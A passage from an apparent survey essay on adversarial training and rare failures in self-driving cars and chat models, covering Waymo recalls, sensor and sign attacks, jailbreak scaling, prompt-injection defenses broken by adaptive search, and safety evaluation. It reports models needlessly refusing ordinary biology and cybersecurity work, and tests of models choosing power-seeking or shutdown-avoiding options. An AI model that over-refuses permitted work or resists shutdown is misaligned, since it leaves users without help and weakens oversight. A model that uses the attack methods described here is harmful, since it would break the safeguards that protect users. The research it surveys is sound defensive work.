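| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks chosen before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
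| Attacks renewed during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training cut crashes by about a third on both tests, including the one with unaltered traffic. Renewing the attacks as the driver improved worked better than fixing them in advance. The hand-written attacks also reduced crashes, but they produced an overcautious driver that covered less of its route.

A driver can also avoid a collision by leaving the road, which doesn't count as a crash. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recorded both collisions and departures from the road. Its "hard" scenes are unaltered recordings with more dangerous traffic. The last two columns average seven tests, five of them adversarial.

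| Training method | Success, normal scenes | Success, hard scenes | Crashes, all tests | Off the road, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 49.8% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| GOOSE | 43.5% | 23.0% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| CAT | 50.5% | 29.5% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 52.2% | 33.2% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 54.5% | 36.5% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 55.5% | 36.5% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

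Here CAT reduced crashes by more than ten points but increased departures from the road by almost as much, so overall success barely changed. Stoler and colleagues show a driver trained with SEAL, another adversarial method, swerving so hard to avoid a merging car that it hit a different one. Training with GOOSE, a third method, gave worse results than training without an adversary on both sets of unaltered scenes, but results varied so much between the four training runs that the difference could be due to chance.

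RCG makes the attacks resemble real accidents. The researchers extracted the movements of 385 road users from surveillance videos of 144 crashes and used them to teach a model what unsafe driving looks like. The search then chose opponent paths close to known unsafe behavior. Training against these attacks mostly improved the driver's success, including against attacks from CAT and SEAL that lacked this guidance. Evidence about natural accidents can make adversarial training more useful, although the driver never trained on the accidents.

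All of these are poor drivers by human standards. Replaying the recorded human's path succeeds in every normal scene and in 97% of the hard ones, while the best of the trained drivers succeeds in 55.5% of normal scenes and 36.5% of hard ones. Large gains are easier to get from a driver that makes many basic mistakes, so they may not carry over to a commercial system.

The most direct test on naturally rare traffic comes from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a method called ADV-0. Where CAT aims only for collisions, ADV-0 tries to lower the driver's whole score, which also covers progress and comfort. It draws the opponent's path y with a probability proportional to

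P(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ),

where J(y) is the driver's expected score against that path. The temperature τ determines how strongly the search favors harmful paths. When τ was close to zero, the opponent always chose the worst path available, and the driver learned less than at a moderate setting, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early on. A very high τ made the traffic close to random, which also worked less well.

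The researchers trained drivers with six learning algorithms and averaged the results. For the last column, they searched Waymo's recordings for scenes with extremely close encounters, violent braking or unusual movements. These scenes are naturally rare inputs because the researchers chose them by what had happened on the road, not by whether their own driver failed.

| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, ADV-0 attacks | Crashes, CAT attacks | Near misses, rare recorded scenes |
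|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 89.5% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 74.5% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 83.0% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 63.5% |

ADV-0 did best throughout, even against attacks from CAT, which it hadn't trained on. In the rare scenes, its drivers came within about a second of a collision on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for drivers trained only on recorded traffic. One weakness of the comparison is that a driver could have fewer near misses by crashing more often, since a near miss means passing close by without colliding. The longer time to collision makes this unlikely here.

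The study also proves that a good score against the adversary guarantees some minimum score in real traffic:

J(real) ≥ J(adversarial) − [√2 γV/(1 − γ)] × √D.

V is the highest possible score, γ discounts later rewards, and D measures how far the adversarial traffic departs from the natural model. With the common choice γ = 0.99, the factor in front of √D is about 140 times V. Even for a perfect driver, the guarantee is zero or negative unless D is below about 0.00005. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the natural model. The measured results are therefore better evidence of transfer than the theorem.

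Other studies suggest that the choice of attacks matters as much as their strength. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) used only attacks that the driver had some way to escape, and adjusted their difficulty on a schedule. This reduced the crash rate by a further 26% relative to CAT, with 59% as many training steps. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found that drivers tended to do best against the generator they had trained with. Varying the intensity of the attacks reduced this overfitting and gave the best overall results on recorded traffic. In *Adv-BMT* (2025), unlike in CAT, renewing the attacks during training worked only slightly better than training on a fixed set.

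Gains from adversarial search have therefore transferred to ordinary conditions more consistently in driving than in image recognition. This is probably because attacks on driving systems resemble bad driving, which also occurs naturally, whereas pixel attacks don't resemble anything a camera would record. The simulators also simplify the problem. CAT's driver senses nearby vehicles and road edges with simulated laser measurements, so it never has to recognize an odd object or read a sign.

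### Rare events on real roads

Commercial robotaxis drive far better than these research systems and fail in different ways. Waymo filed three recalls with NHTSA between December 2025 and July 2026, and described the failures in unusual detail.

The first concerned school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped for a bus but sometimes set off again too early. The software had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which caused no such trouble until an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software in some cars classified the car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Authorities issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions.

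Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after the correction, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online case registry. The correction may still have helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since the correction is almost a year.

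In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected the water as possibly impassable, slowed down and kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, which makes them less likely to meet the rare input but doesn't change how they handle it.

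The third recall covered construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs on two days in April, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on one day in May. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

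More examples might help a car recognize a construction zone, but recognition was only part of the problem. The car in the flood had detected the water, and the cars at the school buses had already stopped. In these cases the software weighed competing considerations badly.

The construction cases also show that failures in a fleet aren't independent. All 13 happened on three days, because cars with the same software met the same sites. The 3/r calculation treats every mile as an independent trial, but a thousand cars passing one unusual site are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A long stretch without a failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the miles were independent.

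Waymo updated its software and returned to freeways in late June. In November 2026 it issued two more recalls, one of them again for driving in closed freeway lanes (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). California had barred its cars from freeways a few days earlier (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). As with the rings in Go, the fix for the known cases didn't cover every variation, although here nobody was searching for the others.

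The other November recall was issued because Waymo's cars sometimes failed to stay stopped when police officers were directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Making a car obey hand signals more reliably fixes a naturally occurring failure, but it could also make the car more likely to obey someone pretending to be an officer.

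### Signs, projections and false echoes

Attackers can also target what a car perceives. Altered signs and projected images have fooled some commercial systems. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues showed that a Tesla and a Mobileye driver-assistance system treated flat images shown for a fraction of a second as real objects. The Tesla stopped in the road when a stop sign appeared briefly in a billboard advertisement. A person might not notice such an image. Requiring an object to stay visible for longer before the car reacts would block the briefest attacks but also delay the reaction to a child who runs into the street.

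Many driverless cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues sent false echoes to the sensor, using a search to choose where to place them. In about 75% of attempts, Baidu's software detected an obstacle that wasn't there. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun and colleagues achieved a success rate of about 80% on several lidar systems.

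Sun and colleagues also found a defense, which checks for the shadow a real car leaves behind it when it blocks the laser. A handful of false echoes leaves no such shadow. This check reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%, and building similar information into the detection network reduced it to 2.3%. Both defenses use a physical fact that the attacker found hard to fake, rather than a larger collection of unusual traffic.

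Newer driving systems use vision-language models, which interpret a scene partly in words and can explain their decisions. Developers hope that broad knowledge from the web will help these models in situations that driving data seldom contain. But the models also read text in the scene, so a sign can mislead them, much as a wrong label written on a picture can mislead CLIP. *CHAI* (2025), a study of attacks on robots and vehicles, used a search to choose the wording and appearance of misleading signs. The signs redirected DriveLM, a research driving model, in about four out of five tests.

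The attack exploits the car's ability to follow written notices, which is useful in ordinary driving. A handwritten notice that a bridge is out is a naturally rare input, and a car that ignores it may drive into a river. More training on such notices should make the car better at following them, but it could also make the car easier to mislead unless it learns which notices to trust.

CAT, ADV-0 and RCG can't show whether experience of rare traffic makes any of these attacks less effective, because their drivers receive accurate simulated measurements of the cars around them. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical systems, one with many more recordings of rare events, and attack both with newly designed signs, projections and false echoes. Sun and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect that the extra recordings alone would help little, since even a varied collection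 of real objects contains no false echoes to learn from.

### People who exploit caution

People can attack a driverless car without special equipment. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilize a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood, and they posted videos of it. Stopping was reasonable, since an unexplained object on the hood could mean something has gone wrong.

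Cars can produce the same effect without an attacker. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Stopping in an unfamiliar situation usually makes an injury less likely, but it is much more disruptive when many cars meet the same situation at once.

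Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planner, anticipated a milder version of the problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). People now hesitate to step into traffic partly because a driver might be distracted or aggressive. If they know a driverless car will always yield, they can cross in front of it whenever they like. His game-theoretic model predicts that such cars would travel slowly in busy city centers, even if nobody wished them harm.

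Adversarial traffic training might make this worse. The hand-written attacks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment trained the car to avoid collisions partly by making less progress, which benefits a pedestrian or another driver who wants to get ahead. ADV-0's search counts lost progress as a failure, so its training also encourages the car to keep moving. But it trains against vehicles whose paths a traffic model rates as plausible, not against people who have learned what makes the car stop.

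## Chat models in ordinary use and under attack

A chat model usually picks each word of its answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. A failure rate averaged over many prompts doesn't show whether every prompt fails occasionally or a few prompts fail every time. Ordinary users would hardly notice the difference, but an attacker can resend one prompt thousands of times or search for a prompt that always works.

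### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose two chat models each give a forbidden answer to 1 in 10,000 prompts. The uniform model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of giving a forbidden answer each time, whatever the prompt. The concentrated model always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never fails on the others.

| Chance that | Uniform model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random prompts include at least one failure | 63% | 63% |
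| A given prompt fails at least once in 30,000 tries | 95% | 0.01% |
| A prompt that has just failed fails again on the next try | 0.01% | 100% |

Anyone can break the uniform model by resending a request often enough. The provider can make this harder by limiting how many prompts an account may send. Resending doesn't help against the concentrated model, but once somebody finds the failing prompt, it works for everyone on the first try. The provider can then patch that prompt, whereas the uniform model has no single prompt to patch. A trigger planted during training would make a model fail in the concentrated way.

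Test results also depend on how many different prompts the tester uses. Suppose a tester collects 100,000 answers, 1,000 to each of 100 prompts. The uniform model will give about ten forbidden answers, while the concentrated model has a 99% chance of giving none. If the tester instead collects one answer to each of 100,000 prompts, both models will fail about ten times, and the tester has to resend the failed prompts to tell the models apart.

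### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that appear only at the larger scale. They define the elicitation probability, p(x), as the chance that an answer to prompt x shows a given behavior. The ordinary failure rate is the average of p(x), but much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest values.

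The worst-query risk of n prompts is the largest p(x) among them. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

For 10,000 prompts, the uniform model has a worst-query risk of 0.01% but an aggregate risk of 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk could also be high in real models even when no single prompt was likely to fail.

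To forecast the largest values, let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each p(x) to a score, −log(−log p(x)), and assume that the highest scores follow a standard pattern from the statistics of extremes. The score of the top prompt then rises in a straight line with log n, which is equivalent to

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the top prompt in 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. The base-10 logarithms are −6 and −4.5, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter when the number of prompts grows tenfold. The formula then predicts about 1 in 2,400 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1 in 340 for the top prompt in 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee the risk even if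 no test prompt had produced a bad answer.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Anthropic's Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk of 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate directly from a model's internal numbers.

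The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of extrapolating the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value, which is the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

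In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for useful instructions. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another experiment comes closer to naturally rare inputs. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. None was an attack. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. When no test prompt had raised that chance above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14, only a little better than the bell curve's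 0.18. The questions were artificial, and a model may choose differently in real work.

### Repeated attempts with random changes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer has forbidden. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that repeatedly changes the form of a forbidden request at random, without changing its meaning, until the model complies. The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

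Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes, 41% within 100 attempts per request and 78% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none when asked once and 50% within 10,000 attempts, while GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000. These are 2024 models, so the rates don't describe current ones, but the way success grew with the number of attempts is still informative.

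Resending the unaltered request also worked sometimes, but much less often. After 500 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending had, depending on the model. When Hughes and colleagues resent a prompt that had succeeded once, it succeeded again about 20% of the time. This rate would be close to zero in the uniform model and 100% in the concentrated model. The real models were in between, as some wordings were far more likely to succeed than others, but few succeeded every time.

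Hughes and colleagues described the growth in the success rate with a formula much like the one for the worst prompt:

−log(success rate after N attempts) = a × N^(−b).

They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

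Such a smooth curve can arise even if each request has a fixed chance of success per attempt. Suppose a third of the requests succeed on 1 attempt in 10, another third on 1 in 1,000, and the rest on 1 in 100,000. After 100 attempts, 37% of requests will have succeeded, after 10,000 attempts 70%, and after a million nearly all. Most requests in each group first succeed within a fairly narrow range of attempts, and the overall rise is slow because that range differs between groups.

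*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth is a clean power law. Other researchers had found that success rises faster after very many attempts, which the paper attributes to the limited number of requests in the tests. In the example, no request is harder than 1 in 100,000, so the curve eventually runs out of resistant requests. A larger set might include harder requests and keep the curve rising slowly for longer. Extrapolating from a few hundred requests may therefore overestimate or underestimate success on requests outside the set.

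### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that random testing never shows them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of such failures, using tiny language models of one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model, given a random string of tokens (words or pieces of words), would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

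Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random strings to measure the true probabilities of its output tokens, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that plain sampling would almost never produce the target.

The more successful approach was importance sampling, which Feng and colleagues had used for car crashes. If P(x) is the natural probability of a string x and M(x) is the score the model gives the target token after reading it, one version draws strings with a probability proportional to

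P(x) × exp(M(x)/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the method favors high-scoring strings. To find these strings, the researchers adapted an algorithm that others had built to jailbreak chat models. The adapted algorithm helped them measure how often the model would fail by chance.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can produce an estimate without finding any failing strings. It records the model's internal state on each of the 65,536 runs and splits each state into two parts. Treating the parts as independent, it combines every first part with every second part, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the target. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

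Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't depend on search. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. A chat model could have failures that are similarly hard to find.

A developer could also use the estimates in training, adjusting a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the method finds failing inputs and the training then corrects them. Activation extrapolation might reduce failures that no search has found, but nobody has shown this for a chat model. Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single tokens and strings of independent tokens, which are very different from conversations.

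Scoring such estimates is difficult in its own right. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton use the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high receives 1.4, so the scoring rule penalizes false reassurance more than false alarms. Because false alarms also do harm, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new family of scoring rules. It also proposes a method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. If one string in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for six stages, the final probability is one in a million, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten.

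### Where extrapolation stops

All these forecasts are for inputs drawn from a stated source, and the curve changes if the source does. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the people sending them don't adapt to the model. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 random variations per request to reach a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when they combined the variations with another known attack. A forecast from the original curve would have been accurate for random variations alone, but would have greatly underestimated the success rate of the combined attack.

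An optimizing attacker also reaches inputs that no random sample would contain. One common automated attack searches for 20 tokens to add to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of that length. The attack typically uses 256,000 queries to find one that works, because it uses the model's scores to choose each change. The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked covered three orders of magnitude, so extending the curve to 10⁹⁴ would be meaningless.

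Circuit Breakers is a form of safety training meant to stop harmful answers as they begin. Hughes and colleagues broke it on 52% of their HarmBench requests after trying 10,000 random variations per request. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts against it, rewarding the model for progress, and broke it on 100% of their requests. The two tests differ in their details, but testing with random variations clearly understated what a trained attacker could do.

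Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common failures if the search covers the wrong kinds of prompts. A developer who wants to know the ordinary failure rate still has to sample ordinary prompts.

### Larger models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger language models, which make fewer ordinary mistakes, are also harder to attack. The study used two families of models and mostly classification tasks, such as spotting spam. Even the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, did well on most of the tasks, so models of very different sizes could be compared. The attacks added a short string of tokens to each text.

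Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an optimized attack fooled the smallest model almost every time, but it fooled the largest, which was about 1,500 times its size, less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that size alone doesn't consistently help a model resist attacks, while more computing power reliably helps the attacker.

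Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness through adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds.

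The study also compared how well training on random strings and training on optimized ones transferred to other attacks. In random-string training, a program drew strings of ten random tokens until the model failed or the budget ran out. This is a search, but about the weakest possible. Random-string training lowered the optimized attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less. Training on the optimized attack protected models of every size against a weaker attack they hadn't trained on.

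That protection depended on where the string appeared. The training attacks had always put it at the end of the text. When the researchers moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones lost more. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

For any given model size, the attacker also had an advantage, because when the developer doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues.

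### Time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them work for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against adversarial attacks, without adversarially training the models for the tasks studied.

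In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. In another set, the model read a web page containing hidden hostile instructions. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for a given attack, the success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer.

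Forty people also tried to get forbidden answers from o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The researchers then tested the prompts that had worked at one reasoning level on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

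The highest reasoning level doubled the effort an attacker needed, but the three middle levels were about equally hard to break. Even at the highest level, a person succeeded after about 23 attempts.

With longer reasoning, a version of o1 that accepts images also generally became more accurate on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, on a set of ordinary photographs, and on attacked versions of the ordinary ones. Few of the defenses tested on image classifiers improved all three. But the attacks had been computed against Google's Bard, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate o1 would be on images optimized to fool it.

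More reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that reworded harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because a reworded request can be innocent enough that answering it breaks no rule.

Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. One attack made o1-mini easier to fool by getting it to think less, although a provider could watch for unusually short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on typical ones at all but the lowest setting, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

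*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the results are mixed because extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, and helps already robust models the most. If so, light training on attacked data would make later reasoning more effective. KataGo's search similarly depended on the same network that misjudged the rings.

### Training on known attacks

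Developers can also train a model on a wide collection of attacks and hope that it learns to resist new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested three such defenses, including Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. A standard set of attacks succeeded against it only 2% of the time, but a search designed for the defense succeeded 96% of the time.

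Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. The collections contain prompts that worked on earlier models. Training on these prompts may remove those failures, but an attacker can use prompts unlike them.

Other types of defense did little better. Two of them reminded the model of the user's real instructions. Standard attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Other defenses used separate filters to screen text for attacks. A search guided by each filter's confidence score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against a fourth. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

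Hiding how the MELON defense worked from attackers added some protection, but not much. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless replacement for the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew the details succeeded 95% of the time.

People remained better attackers than automated search. More than 500 participants in an online competition collectively broke every task in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them. A defense tested only against automated attacks may therefore be weaker than it appears.

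Some commercial safeguards have become much harder to break since then. In the June 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different levels of protection, Anthropic calls breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This describes the effort an attack takes, which is a more useful measure than a success rate on old prompts.

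### Rarely used languages

Training on more varied ordinary data ought to prevent jailbreaks that rely on translation. In 2023, people could often get past GPT-4's refusals by translating a request into a language with few speakers online, although the model refused nearly all the same requests in English. It had learned enough of these languages to answer but had seen few examples of refusing in them. Requests in such languages are rare but also occur naturally, because some people ask questions in them every day.

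Such a gap can have little effect on the ordinary failure rate. Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests in every language except one, where it answers 40%, and that language accounts for 1 in 1,000 requests. The average failure rate is 1.04%. Training that fixed the gap would lower the average to 1%, a change that few tests would detect. But it would cut the success rate of an attacker who translates every request into that language from 40% to 1%.

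The gain comes from covering the inputs the attacker uses. Languages are also easier to cover than the rings in Go, because the list of languages is known and each has ordinary text a model can learn from. The protection doesn't extend to other attacks, and an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt can try several hundred times.

*Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports minimal differences across seven widely used languages. That suggests safety training now carries over well among languages with plenty of data, but the 2023 weakness was in languages with little data. Testing whether wider coverage has fixed this weakness would require making the same harmful requests in those languages and letting an attacker choose whichever language works best.

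### Ordinary errors and needless refusals

Adversarial training often made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, but the language classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained this way usually stayed as accurate on unattacked texts or improved. One possible reason is that the attacks only added a string to the original text, so a model could learn to ignore the addition without losing useful information.

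Training a chat model to refuse disguised harmful requests could also teach it to refuse harmless requests that look similar, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Developers therefore measure needless refusals alongside harmful answers.

Over several releases, Anthropic's models came to refuse harmful requests more reliably, but needless refusals went up and down. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that the share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4 5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the Claude Opus 4.5 card, gives 99.78% for that model. The share of harmless requests on sensitive topics that were needlessly refused was 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5.

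A 99.78% rate of proper answers to harmful requests doesn't show how an attacker would fare. If every request had the same 0.22% chance of an improper answer each time it was sent, sending any one of them about 1,400 times would produce at least one improper answer with 95% probability. If the failures were concentrated in a few requests, resending the others would achieve nothing. A developer could find out which is the case by sampling many answers to each request, as Jones and colleagues did.

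The 2026 cards show that a model can give fewer harmful answers without needlessly refusing more requests. On child safety, *Section 8* reports that Mythos Preview refused 0.04% of harmless requests, down from 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6, while remaining about as safe as earlier models. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that the model kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Coding was an exception for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic notes in that model's card (June 2026) that, in cybersecurity tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

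None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial training, because developers change the model, its safety training and often the tests between releases. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with adversarial prompts and one without, and compare how often they refuse harmless requests.

Safeguards around the model caused the largest problems for ordinary users in 2026. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards detect a possible biology or cybersecurity risk, the request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed that this did not happen in more than 95% of sessions. But *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test by the firm Vals AI in which Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.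 Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks on a test of long professional tasks, and the safeguards had flagged some ordinary science questions.

These refusals are concentrated in the same way as the concentrated model's failures. Most people never get one, but a biologist may get them all day, and rephrasing may not help. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the general version has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

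## A language model trained never to describe injuries

Few studies have measured both random failures and failures found by deliberate search in the same language system. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured both in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a study at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They trained a filter to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries to its characters, then paid people to find descriptions of injuries that the filter would accept. After adversarial training, finding such a description took twice as long. The failure rate on randomly drawn stories did not measurably change, but it was already so low that the test could easily have missed a large improvement.

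### The task and the filter

The system receives three sentences of a story and has to add a fourth that introduces no new injury. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on an archive of fan fiction but not trained to avoid injuries, writes the fourth sentence. A much smaller model, a classifier, then estimates the probability that the sentence introduces a new injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times. A catastrophic failure occurs when the classifier accepts a sentence that introduces a new injury.

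Contractors labeled 166,210 story snippets to train the first version of the classifier. About 10% contained injuries, because the researchers had selected stories in which injuries were likely. They counted every "unsure" label as an injury to make the classifier cautious.

They then set the threshold as low as they could without spoiling the stories. To measure quality, they asked contractors to choose between pairs of sentences and estimated how often the filtered system's sentence would beat an unfiltered one, counting a tie as half a win. A filter that did no harm to the stories would score 50%. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the score stayed above 48%. This was about 0.2%, so the classifier rejects any sentence that it gives more than about a 1 in 500 chance of containing an injury.

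With this threshold, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets and 50% to 60% of the sentences the generator proposed in use. The filtered system still scored 49.3% for quality, with a margin of error of 0.7 points. Strictness had little effect on quality because most stories can continue in many harmless ways, so the system could replace a rejected sentence with another.

### Three sources of adversarial examples

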